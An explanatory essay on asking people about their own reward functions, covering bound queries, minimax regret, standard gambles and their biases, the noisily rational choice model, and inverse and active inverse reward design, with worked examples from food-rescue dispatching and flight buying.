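# Asking people about their own reward functions

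## Reward functions and the assumption that people answer consistently

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better ones. Machines that plan, or that learn by trial and error, use a reward function as their goal. The function is easy to write for a board game (one point for a win), but few people could write one for driving a car or sharing out donated food. One way to address this is to ask the people concerned questions whose answers are evidence about their reward functions. These questions are called reward queries, and most methods that use them assume that people know their reward function and answer consistently.

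The Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue takes calls from shops with surplus food and decides which charity gets each load. It wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes building one by questioning the nonprofit's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient charities. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two charities should get the food. The charities differed in travel time, local poverty, number of clients and other factors. A program fitted a scoring rule to the answers. In another session, participants wrote their own scoring rule, assigning points for factors such as a poor neighbourhood or a short drive. The researchers then showed each person both rules, without revealing which was which, and asked which better represented their thinking. Of the 15 people who got that far, 10 picked the program's rule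 and 5 picked the one they had written.

The split is weak evidence, because the group was small and many participants had trained the learned rule last, when their views had settled, but the individual cases are more informative. One staff member thought about daily operations when she compared charities, and gave weight to travel time. When she scored the factors in the abstract, she favoured income and poverty. She chose the learned rule, though she liked that her own rule pushed her to think beyond operations. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, even though it agreed with 76 per cent of his answers to new questions and the learned rule agreed with 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles and distrusted his case-by-case answers.

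### The decision problem behind the questions

Researchers usually place the reward function inside a Markov decision process, a simple model of making decisions one after another. It has four main parts. The states are the situations that can arise, such as one where a load of bread has come in and one pantry has had nothing for six weeks. The actions are the choices available in each state, here the charities that could receive the bread. The transitions are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and the action. The rewards are numbers, written r(s, a) for action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

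A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its score is the sum of the rewards that result from following it, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, giving r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 now and another 10 at the next step add up to 19. The best policy has the highest expected total.

A program can estimate the transitions from records of past deliveries, but rewards differ from one user to the next, and nobody can observe them directly outside very simple settings (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*). The learner, the program that draws conclusions from the answers, therefore starts with a set of possible reward functions and a probability for each. Every answer raises the probability of the functions that made it likely and lowers that of the others. The resulting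 probabilities are called the posterior.

### Five kinds of question

In the most direct query, a person states a reward, as the food-rescue participants did when they wrote points beside each factor. According to Regan and Boutilier, decision analysts have long recognised that people find it extremely difficult to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences.

A bound query, "Is r(s, a) ≥ b?", is easier to answer because it needs only a yes or a no. If a dispatcher has already placed the reward for a delivery between 0 and 30, either answer to "Is it at least 15?" halves the range.

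The learner can also propose candidate reward functions and have the person choose among them. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) imagine a traveller called Alice whose software buys her plane tickets. It offers her two candidates, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the software infers that she minds flying overnight more than she minds paying the extra two dollars. It could have written out this guess and asked her to confirm it: "You would pay two dollars more to avoid an overnight flight. Is that right?" A written statement is easy to read, and Alice can correct it as well as accept or reject it.

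When people compare behaviours, they are not asked about the reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the method developers use to train chatbots on human judgements, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he got from two chatbots in February 2025, and asks which is better. There is no correct answer to look up. A reader who prefers one poem has expressed no opinion about rewards in general, and the learner has to find a reward function that would explain this preference along with thousands of others.

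### What asking adds to watching

The older alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. But different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. When they do, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

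Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem. A train conductor can stay on the current track or divert to another. One possible conductor minimises the number of people harmed, while another refuses to divert a train into anybody. They act differently only when staying on course would harm more people than diverting, and diverting would still harm someone. An observer might never see that situation, but a questioner can describe it and ask what the conductor should do.

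Reddy and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm. A program learns how its environment behaves, invents stretches of behaviour in it, and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It chooses stretches for which its current estimates of the reward differ, for which it predicts a very high or very low reward, or which look unlike anything the user has labelled. In a navigation task, the method learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the machine it trained never entered one. Machines trained by earlier methods failed 75 per cent of the time. However, the users in these tests were simulated. A simulated user has a reward function by construction and can report it, so the result is evidence that the questions were good, but not that a person could answer them. In a follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), the machine learned about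 its surroundings by watching a human who already knew how to move through them safely, then asked for human feedback on imagined scenes, both safe and unsafe.

To answer a direct question about their reward function, a person must both know it and be able to report it. The algorithms assume that people know it. Reddy and colleagues state that "the user knows the rewards" as a premise, although they also note that people struggle to introspect and to describe practical tasks as rewards. Mindermann and colleagues make the weaker assumption that a machine's designer knows the true reward function "implicitly". This is more believable, because someone may recognise a good flight on sight without being able to write down the weights behind that judgement.

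Regan and Boutilier warn that people reporting rewards may confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, since a state can seem good merely because it leads to other good states. For example, a dispatcher might rate a delivery highly because it will make tomorrow's deliveries easier. A planning machine already counts tomorrow's rewards, so it would count that advantage twice.

### The assumption in its parts

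For reward queries, the rational-agent assumption is that people know their reward function and answer consistently. This assumption has four parts.

1. A stable reward function exists. The person has one, and it stays the same while the questioning goes on.
2. The person has access to it, at least well enough to answer the question put.
3. Equivalent questions get equivalent answers, whatever their wording, order or format.
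4. Errors are random. The person sometimes gives the wrong answer, but without leaning in any particular direction.

A person could have stable values and little idea what they are, or know them well and still be swayed by how a question is phrased.

A reward function always returns the same number for the same state and action, but human preferences "constantly drift", in Lambert's words. Giving every outcome a number also implies that a person can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that some values may have no common measure, and that people often construct a preference from their reasons and values only when a choice comes up, so they have no finished preference to consult beforehand.

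It can be hard to tell which part has failed. One volunteer in the food-rescue study sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, then decided while writing her own rule that size should not matter. Size may never have mattered to her and her early answers may have contained random errors, or she may have had no view on size until the exercise made her form one. Her answers fit both explanations. The case of the staff member whose two rules conflicted is similar. Her answers were inconsistent only if comparing charities and scoring factors are the same question in two formats, and she might reasonably reply that one was about what works in practice and the other about what the charity should aspire to.

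### The noisily rational model

Since people plainly do make mistakes, researchers rarely assume error-free answers. Their standard model is the noisily rational one, also known as Boltzmann rationality after a formula in statistical physics:

P(choose i) ∝ exp(β × reward of i)

To turn this into a probability, one divides the term for option i by the sum of the same terms for all the options. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the chance of picking the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in reward)), which gives these values:

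| β | Reward difference of 0.1 | Reward difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

At β = 0, the person chooses between the two options at random. At β = 5, they almost never choose wrongly when the rewards differ by 1, but they still make mistakes when the rewards are nearly equal.

The formula also determines how much the learner should infer from an answer. Suppose two candidate reward functions start out equally probable. The nearer charity is better by 1 under the first, and the farther charity is better by 1 under the second. If the person picks the nearer charity, the posterior probability of the first candidate rises from 0.50 to 0.73 with β = 1, and to 0.99 with β = 5. Now suppose the learner assumes β = 5 but the person's true value is 1. The person will pick the worse charity about 27 times in 100, and if that happens on the first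 answer, the learner becomes 99 per cent sure of the wrong candidate. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) supports this with theory and experiments in which overestimating β was particularly harmful. If β is infinite, each answer rules out every candidate that disagrees with it, so one mistake permanently eliminates the true reward function.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same formula to much more than comparisons. They interpret almost any human signal as a choice from a set of options. For example, someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over leaving it running. On this view, even a reward function that someone has written out in full is a choice among all those they could have written, so the learner treats it as noisy evidence and judges it by the behaviour it would produce. Jeon and colleagues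 also offer a justification for the formula. If all one knows about a person is that their choices come within some margin of the best reward on average, the noisily rational model adds the least further information, and a wider margin means a lower β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the model to older theories in psychology and economics, which assumed that each option has a hidden utility and that people perceive it with some distortion.

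The formula contains all four parts of the assumption. The reward does not depend on time, so it cannot change between questions. It directly governs the person's choice, so the person must have access to it in some form. The formula has no term for wording, so wording cannot affect the answer. Errors are independent of one another and become rarer as the difference in reward grows.

Critics most often attack the model's assumption that errors are random. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call such models too simplistic and want personal, contextual and dynamic models of people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list systematic errors, including framing effects, in which a change in wording alone changes the answer. In the model's defence, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a noisily rational model can approximate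 many known biases if the learner estimates β from the data.

Estimating β helps when a bias makes answers less reliable, but not when the bias pushes them all the same way. Suppose a person's reward for charity A is higher than for charity B by 1, and the wording of the question adds 2 to the appeal of B. At β = 1, the person will choose B 73 per cent of the time. After 100 such answers, a learner that compares "A is better by 1" with "B is better by 1" will typically favour the wrong one by odds of about 10²⁰ to 1. Its estimate of β will look normal, because someone who really preferred B would have answered in the same way. More answers would average out random errors, but here they make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. The learner also cannot work out the person's biases and rewards together without further assumptions because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, even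 a person who acts against their own preferences would fit the data.

### Why a single number means nothing

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which Skalse and colleagues call positive linear scaling, does not change which behaviour is best. If three charities have rewards of 12, 20 and 15, the second is the best choice, and it is still the best choice when the rewards are 120, 200 and 150. The same holds over many steps, because each policy's total reward is multiplied by the same factor and the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the ranking.

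In the food-rescue study, Lee and colleagues set no limits on the scores, though their examples ran from 0 to 30. A participant who gave 30 points for severe poverty and 10 for a short drive wrote the same rule as one who gave 300 and 100. Before showing people their two rules, the researchers divided the scores in each rule by the largest one to make the rules comparable.

A reward difference of 1 at β = 5 gives exactly the same choice probabilities as a difference of 5 at β = 1. It is therefore impossible to tell from choices alone how much a person cares and how reliably they choose.

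People can say which behaviour is better without a scale, but they need one to answer a query that mentions a number. They can't answer "Is this delivery worth at least 15?" until two other outcomes have numbers, such as 0 for letting the food spoil and 30 for getting it to the neediest pantry in the city. A value of 15 is then halfway between those two outcomes.

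## Asking whether a reward is above a given number

A machine can often find the best policy without knowing the rewards exactly. Suppose the reward for taking a load of bread to one pantry is between 12 and 20, no other delivery is worth more than 10, and today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow. The bread should go to that pantry, and asking the dispatcher whether the reward is 14 or 17 would waste her time. Regan and Boutilier presented a method based on this observation at a conference in 2009. Because people struggle to state exact rewards, they looked for the least precision that would still give an optimal or nearly optimal policy.

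Their learner keeps a lower and an upper limit for every reward and narrows them with bound queries ("Is r(s, a) ≥ b?"). It permanently discards every reward function outside the limits and treats the rest as possible, with no posterior over which are likelier. Hines and Larson (2010), in *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects*, favour this approach because it needs less information than averaging over the possible functions, which requires knowing how common each one is in the population.

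### Limiting the worst loss

Since the learner cannot average, it chooses a policy by minimax regret, which has a definition in three steps.

1. The regret of a policy under one reward function is the best total reward available under that function, minus the total that the policy earns.
2. The maximum regret of a policy is its largest regret under any reward function that is still possible.
3. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve.

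With V(π, r) for the expected total reward of policy π under reward function r, this becomes:

minimax regret = min over π of max over r of [max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r)]

Suppose a machine has to choose once between two actions. Action A is worth between 0 and 10, and action B between 4 and 6. At worst, the machine gets 6 less than it could have, either by choosing B when A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, or by choosing A when A is worth 0 and B is worth 6.

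| Policy | Loss if A = 10, B = 4 | Loss if A = 0, B = 6 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Always B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A or B with equal probability | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Tossing a coin guarantees an expected loss of at most 3, and no other policy can guarantee less, though the machine may still lose 6 on a single toss. A planner that maximized only the lowest possible total would always pick B, which brings at least 4, and would lose 6 if A turned out to be worth 10 and B 4.

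Now the machine asks, "Is A worth at least 5?" and the person says yes. A is now known to be worth between 5 and 10, so always choosing A would lose at most 1. The machine can do slightly better by choosing A with probability 6/7. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, it loses 6 with probability 1/7. If A is worth 5 and B is worth 6, it loses 1 with probability 6/7. The expected loss is about 0.86 in both cases. If the person had said no, the machine could have guaranteed the same maximum expected loss by choosing B with probability 6/7.

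### Which question to ask next

Regan and Boutilier tested two rules for choosing the question. Under the simpler rule, the learner finds the reward with the largest gap between its limits and asks whether that reward is at least the midpoint. In the example, A has a gap of 10 and B has a gap of 2, so the learner asks about A. Asking whether B is worth at least 5 would have lowered the guaranteed loss only from 3 to about 2.73, whatever the answer.

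In a task with many states, the largest gap may belong to a situation that hardly ever arises. The other rule multiplies each gap by how often a policy is expected to visit that state and take that action. Suppose the dispatcher's reward for a delivery during a flood has a gap of 30, but the machine would make 0.1 such deliveries on average. An ordinary bread delivery has a gap of 8, and the machine would make five on average. The weighted gaps are 3 and 40, so the learner asks about the bread delivery.

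The rule takes its visit counts from two policies. One is the current policy, the machine's best choice so far. The other is the adversarial policy, which beats the current one by the most under the least favourable reward function still possible. The rule includes the adversarial policy because the current policy might be missing something good in a place it never goes. If the rule used only the current policy's visit counts, that place would get a weight of zero and the learner would never ask about it.

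### One false answer

The guarantee depends on every answer being true. Suppose the person said yes to "Is A worth at least 5?" but A is really worth 2 and B is worth 6. The machine chooses A six times out of seven and loses 4 each time it does, for an expected loss of 3.43. That is four times the guaranteed limit of 0.86. It is also worse than asking nothing and tossing the coin, which has an expected loss of 2.

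The learner cannot discover the mistake. After the yes, it asks only about values of A between 5 and 10, so it might next ask whether A is worth at least 7.5. The person can truthfully say no to this and every later question, and the learner will still settle on a value just above 5. In terms of the noisily rational model, the learner has assumed that β is infinite.

Regan and Boutilier tested the method on simulated users with known reward functions, so none of the answers were false. In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the method needed fewer than 100 questions on average to prove that a policy was optimal. It did this by reducing minimax regret to zero, which means that no reward function that was still possible would favour a different policy. At that point, 67.8 per cent of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a larger computing task with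 900 state-action pairs, regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only about 12 per cent of the pairs.

These results support the claim that a machine can act well on rough knowledge of the rewards. They also show how much the method relies on each answer. In the computing task, all 200 questions were about roughly 108 pairs, fewer than two questions per pair, so there was little repetition that might have exposed a mistake.

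### From a number to a gamble

A bound query needs a scale, such as the one from 0 for spoiled food to 30 for food that reaches the neediest pantry. Regan and Boutilier turn the query into a standard gamble, a choice between a sure outcome and a lottery, so that people don't have to use the scale themselves. To find out whether some other delivery is worth at least 15, the learner offers the dispatcher either that delivery for certain or a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes, which is worth 15 on average. If she prefers the certain delivery, the learner takes this as a yes. To test a bound of 24, it would raise the chance of the best outcome to 80 per cent.

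*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) had already used standard gambles to reduce minimax regret with as few questions as possible. With these gambles, the dispatcher no longer has to think in units of reward, but the learner has to assume that she values a lottery at the average reward of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is the assumption of expected utility theory, in which "utility" corresponds to reward.

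People depart from the theory in predictable ways. Hines and Larson give a well-known example. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. If $0 has a utility of 0, this means $3,000 has more than 0.8 times the utility of $4,000. But people also tend to prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, which means $3,000 has less than 0.8 times the utility of $4,000, so no utility function fits both preferences.

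One explanation comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Under the formula that Hines and Larson take from this literature, a person treats a 10 per cent chance as about 19 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 71 per cent.

This would affect the dispatcher's answers. Suppose a delivery is really worth 24 to her, and the learner asks her to choose between it and a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome. The lottery is worth 27, so she should take it. But if the chance feels like 71 per cent, the lottery seems worth only about 21, and she keeps the delivery. The learner then raises its lower limit to 27, which rules out the true value.

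Hines and Larson measured the effect with simulated users who distorted probabilities in this way. They asked standard gamble questions until minimax regret was at most 0.01, on a scale where the best outcome was worth 1, and then checked the actual regret. It exceeded the guaranteed maximum in 31.5 per cent of runs, and by more than 0.15 in 4 per cent. They made the test hard by choosing decisions with probabilities near 0 or 1, where the distortion matters most. They also treated the distortion as part of what the user wanted when they calculated regret. Someone who considers it a mistake would use the real probabilities and get different figures.

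### Different gambles, different utilities

Another problem, shown in experiments with people, is that the same person can give different utilities depending on which part of the comparison they fill in. In the probability format, the sure outcome is fixed and the person says what chance of the best outcome would make the lottery equally good. In the certainty format, the probability is fixed and the person says which sure outcome would be as good as the lottery.

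*Debiasing or regularisation* (Sugden, 2022) describes a check for consistency. A person is given an outcome and asked what probability of winning would make a lottery match it. They are then asked which sure outcome matches a lottery with that probability. A consistent person would name the original outcome, but people usually name a better one.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people both kinds of question in four experiments and found serious inconsistencies in every one. They found that random errors can bias the estimated utilities, but not in the pattern they observed. Their preferred explanation is that the probability format makes people treat the sure outcome as something they already have, so they see the lottery as risking a loss.

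Sugden illustrates this with a prize. The winner can take €100 or a lottery with equal chances of €0 and €250. They may see both options as gains, or feel that they already have the €100 and would be risking it for a chance at another €150. Since people tend to dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, the lottery is less attractive when seen the second way.

A gamble version of the bound query resembles the probability format, because the delivery stays fixed while the learner changes the chance of the best outcome from one question to the next. *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble* (Oliver, 2003) reports that the probability format generally gives higher values than the certainty format. If the same is true of bound queries, the learner will overestimate middling rewards, and the machine will be too reluctant to risk a middling outcome for a better one.

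Changing the lottery's outcomes also changes the results. Oliver interviewed 30 students and graduates about years of healthy life. In a typical question, they chose between 20 years for certain and a treatment that would give 40 years if it worked and cause immediate death if it failed. Someone who wanted at least an 80 per cent chance of success before choosing the treatment valued 20 years at 0.8, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for 40 years.

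Oliver then changed the outcome of failure, for instance from death to 10 more years of life. If the same person had valued 10 years at 0.5, they should now accept a 60 per cent chance of success, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If they demanded 70 per cent, that would imply a value of 0.85. In three of the four comparisons where he changed the outcome of failure, the new values tended to be significantly higher than the original ones. He found no significant differences in the three comparisons where he changed only the outcome of success.

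Even the order in which an interviewer tries probabilities may matter. *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants of the standard gamble method* (Brazier and Dolan, 2005), an unpublished discussion paper, compared two procedures for valuing states of health. In one, the interviewer alternated between low and high chances of success (10 per cent, 90 per cent, 20 per cent and so on). In the other, people worked through a printed list that began at 100 per cent. The 58 participants, all from Sheffield's medical school, used both procedures, but for different states of health.

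For the states that people valued first, the list gave higher average values, by as much as 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison was between two groups, so it does not show that any one person gave inconsistent answers. But the groups had rated the same states almost identically on a simple scale beforehand, so the procedure is the likelier cause of the difference. People using the list refused to take any risk in 25 of 203 answers, compared with 6 of 203 for the other procedure. Regan and Boutilier's learner also moves up and down the scale, because it chooses each bound to reduce regret, and this movement may influence the answers.

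### Reward now and value later

Regan and Boutilier warn about confusing immediate reward with long-term value. This confusion can change which action the machine chooses. Suppose delivery A is worth 8 today and has no later effect, while delivery B is worth 4 today and allows another delivery worth 3 tomorrow. With no discounting, A is better by 8 to 7.

The learner asks whether B is worth at least 6. The dispatcher thinks about both days and says yes, although the immediate reward is only 4. If the learner then estimates B's reward today at 7, the machine will add tomorrow's 3, get a total of 10, choose B and lose 1. The dispatcher judged B's overall value correctly, but she answered a question about long-term value when the question was meant to be about today's reward.

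A standard gamble does not prevent this, because she can just as easily think about tomorrow when she compares B with a lottery. To answer as the learner intends, she would have to imagine making the delivery and ignore everything that follows from it, which is odd when the delivery's main purpose may be to make the next one possible.

### Attempts at repair

Regan and Boutilier proposed extending their method to allow for noisy answers. The learner could then no longer give an absolute guarantee. If the yes to "Is A worth at least 5?" might be wrong, A could still be worth 0, and the worst possible loss remains 3. But if both answers seemed equally likely beforehand and people answer correctly nine times out of ten, the probability that the loss is at most 0.86 is at least 90 per cent.

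Later work on choosing questions has often used probabilities from the start. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues choose questions for recommender systems by how much the answer is expected to improve the recommendation. They introduce a faster way to find good questions when there are very many items to recommend. Regan and Boutilier next worked on speed too. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), they calculate minimax regret from a small set of policies, each optimal for some possible reward function.

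Allowing for noise helps with occasional slips, but people's errors in judging gambles tend to go in particular directions. Hines and Larson therefore designed questions whose answers do not depend on how a person distorts probabilities. They first find a probability p that the person gives half as much weight as 1 − p. For their simulated users, p is about 24 per cent. They then ask the person to adjust one of two lotteries until both seem equally good. Because the weights are in a known ratio, they cancel out, and the answer identifies an outcome whose utility is halfway between two known ones.

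In simulations, these questions reduced minimax regret efficiently, after an average of 14 preliminary questions to find p. But they require more from people than a yes or no. Hines and Larson did not test the questions on people, and they acknowledge that people may be unable to compare the lotteries precisely enough.

Probabilities also may not be the right thing to correct. When Oliver adjusted his participants' answers for distorted probabilities, the answers became no more consistent overall. When he adjusted only for the dislike of losses, counting a loss as 2.25 times as important as a gain, six of his seven comparisons showed no significant inconsistency. This adjustment is large, changing a stated value of 0.8 to 0.64. But with only 30 people, the test could easily have missed remaining inconsistencies, and the 2.25 figure came from experiments with money.

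In *QALYs without bias*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured these tendencies separately for each of 99 students and found both. They compared standard gambles with a method that asks how many healthy years would be as good as a longer time in poor health. The two methods gave significantly different values for all three health states, but the differences disappeared once the researchers corrected for each person's tendencies. The sessions took about 55 minutes, which would be a long interview for a dispatcher. Agreement between the methods does not prove that the corrected values are right, and Lipman and colleagues call for further validation.

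Johnson and Schkade (1989), in *Bias in Utility Assessments*, found that the size and direction of the bias depend on the probability in the gamble and the difference between its outcomes. Showing people a number as a starting point can also change the bias. A learner that varies its gambles from question to question would therefore need to vary its correction too, although a fixed correction would be quicker.

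Sugden has a more basic objection. Correcting a bias requires knowing what the unbiased preference would be, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask which of the winner's two views of the €100 prize reveals their true preference. He would still let researchers adjust the answers to obey expected utility theory, provided they present this as their own judgement about how to make decisions for other people. On this view, a designer who corrects a dispatcher's answers is partly deciding what the dispatcher's reward function should be.

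None of these corrections deals with the confusion between immediate reward and long-term value. The experiments use outcomes such as a sum of money or 20 years of life, and people value each as a complete result, with no further decisions to follow. Asking people to compare longer stretches of behaviour can avoid this problem. A dispatcher who chooses between two full weeks of deliveries can see what each delivery led to, so she does not have to separate today's reward from tomorrow's. The learner must then infer how much each delivery contributed to her choice.

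## Asking a designer to choose among candidate reward functions

A person can also judge a whole reward function by the behaviour it leads to, without putting a value on any single step. Many designers already write a reward function, watch what the machine does with it, and change it until the behaviour looks right. But they see the machine only in the situations they try, and the function may fail in others.

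*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer whose robot has to travel to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot later comes to lava, which she never considered. The score her function gives lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

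### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the function she wrote a proxy, and inverse reward design is their method for inferring the true reward function from it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour, judged by her true reward function, in the training environment, meaning the conditions she had in mind. As a formula:

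P(proxy | true reward function) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in the training environment)

This applies the noisily rational model to the designer, whose options are all the proxy reward functions she could have written. One of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use can be interpreted as working out how a machine following the proxy would behave in the training environment, then learning as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

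Suppose the learner assigns a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that the engineer doesn't mind lava and 0.5 to the hypothesis that she wants the robot never to enter it. There is no lava in the training environment, so any behaviour there earns the same true reward under both hypotheses. Her proxy is so equally likely under both, and the probabilities stay at 0.5, even though the learner has found out that she prefers dirt to grass.

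The robot then plans cautiously by drawing a sample of reward functions from the posterior, scoring each step of a route by the lowest reward any of them assigns, and taking the route with the highest total. Some of the sampled functions penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it. The result depends on where the zero point of the rewards is set. If every function gives one action a reward of zero, the robot will take that action unless another has a higher reward under all the sampled functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they set the zero point at the robot's average behaviour in training.

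"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally, even when they had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the robots that took the proxy literally. Inverse reward design had difficulty because the behaviour it reasoned from depended on the labels, while the reward function it had to infer depended on the raw measurements.

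The researchers picked some proxies at random and wrote the others themselves, so no human designers took part. They point out that a robot this cautious would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, since both are unfamiliar. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving the problem.

### Choosing from a short list

Mindermann and colleagues developed the follow-up questions into a separate method called active inverse reward design. The learner repeatedly gives the designer a few candidate reward functions to choose from and updates its posterior after each choice.

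Their example is Alice's flight-buying software. She first gives it a weight of −1 per dollar of the price, and it buys a $6 flight with a stop. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop, so she adds a weight of −5 per stop. The software then buys the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and she considers the job done. She would also pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgot to include this. The next time she travels, the software buys a cheap overnight flight when she would have preferred a daytime one.

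Her finished function can't tell the learner how much she minds flying overnight. Suppose she had three flights to choose from, and the learner is considering an overnight penalty of either $3 or $0. The flights have these total rewards:

| Flight | Overnight penalty of $3 | Overnight penalty of $0 |
|---|---|---|
| $7, nonstop, overnight | −10 | −7 |
| $8, one stop, daytime | −13 | −13 |
| $6, one stop, overnight | −14 | −11 |

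The $7 flight is the best under both hypotheses. If Alice chooses among three candidates, each of which leads to buying a different flight, and β = 1, she will choose the one for the $7 flight with probability 0.94 if the penalty is $3 and 0.98 if it is $0. That choice lowers the probability of the $3 penalty only from 0.50 to 0.49, which is the wrong direction.

The learner therefore leaves out the best flight. It offers Alice two candidate reward functions that both ignore stops. One penalises overnight flights and would lead to buying the $8 flight, and the other depends only on price and would lead to buying the $6 flight. The update has four steps.

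1. The learner works out which flight each candidate would buy.
2. It compares the two flights under each hypothesis. Since both have one stop, stops make no difference. With a $3 penalty, the $8 flight is better by 1. With no penalty, it is worse by 2.
3. It applies the noisily rational model with β = 1. The probability that Alice chooses the candidate that buys the $8 flight is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73 if the penalty is $3, and 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.12 if it is $0.
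4. Alice chooses that candidate. Both hypotheses started at 0.50, so the probability of the $3 penalty is now 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86.

If she had chosen the other candidate, the probability of the $3 penalty would have fallen to 0.23.

Alice would not want either of these reward functions in her software, but her choice between them is more informative than her choice of the best one. The same flight is best under both hypotheses, but the second-best flight differs. This matters in another city with no nonstop flight, where the second-best option may be all she can get. Mindermann and colleagues also explain the advantage by counting possible answers. A designer who never makes mistakes can give ten possible answers when she picks the best of ten candidates. If she compares them two at a time, she can eventually rank all ten, which gives 3,628,800 possible orders.

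Short lists also reduce computation. The formula for inverse reward design divides by a sum over every proxy the designer could have written, and the learner must work out the resulting behaviour for each. When the designer chooses between two candidates, the sum has only two terms.

### Finding the most informative question

The learner chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward function. Mindermann and colleagues calculate this as a difference between two quantities:

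information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward function were known

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. Before Alice answers the question about the $6 and $8 flights, the learner assigns a 43 per cent chance to her choosing the $8 flight, which is an uncertainty of 0.98 bits. Even if her overnight penalty were known, her answer would still be uncertain because she sometimes makes mistakes. That uncertainty averages 0.68 bits over the two hypotheses, so the expected gain is 0.30 bits. When all three flights are on offer, the expected gain is only about 0.02 bits.

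Subtracting the second quantity keeps the learner from asking questions whose answers are merely hard to predict. If two candidates led to equally good flights, Alice would be equally likely to pick either, so her answer would have one bit of uncertainty. That uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew her reward function exactly, so the gain would be zero.

Checking every possible question would take too long, because there are about 75 million ways to choose five candidates from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues instead build the list one candidate at a time, adding whichever increases the information gain the most. This takes no more than 500 calculations, and in their tests it worked as well as searching 10,000 random lists.

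### Setting a few weights

When two candidates differ in many ways, it can be hard to decide which is better. Mindermann and colleagues therefore introduced feature queries, in which the learner fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest. They imagine an interface where the designer could move a slider for each free weight and see how the machine's behaviour changes. The learner chooses which weights to leave free and which values to give the others, again to maximise information gain.

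For instance, the learner might set the weight on price to −1 per dollar, ignore stops, and ask Alice to choose the overnight penalty. With the three flights above, the software would buy the $6 flight at any penalty below $2 and the $8 flight at any penalty above it. If Alice moves the slider to $3, the learner infers only that she prefers the $8 flight, and it would infer the same if she had moved it to $9. Using only the resulting purchase suits people who find it hard to put exact numbers on their preferences, but it discards the number when someone does know it.

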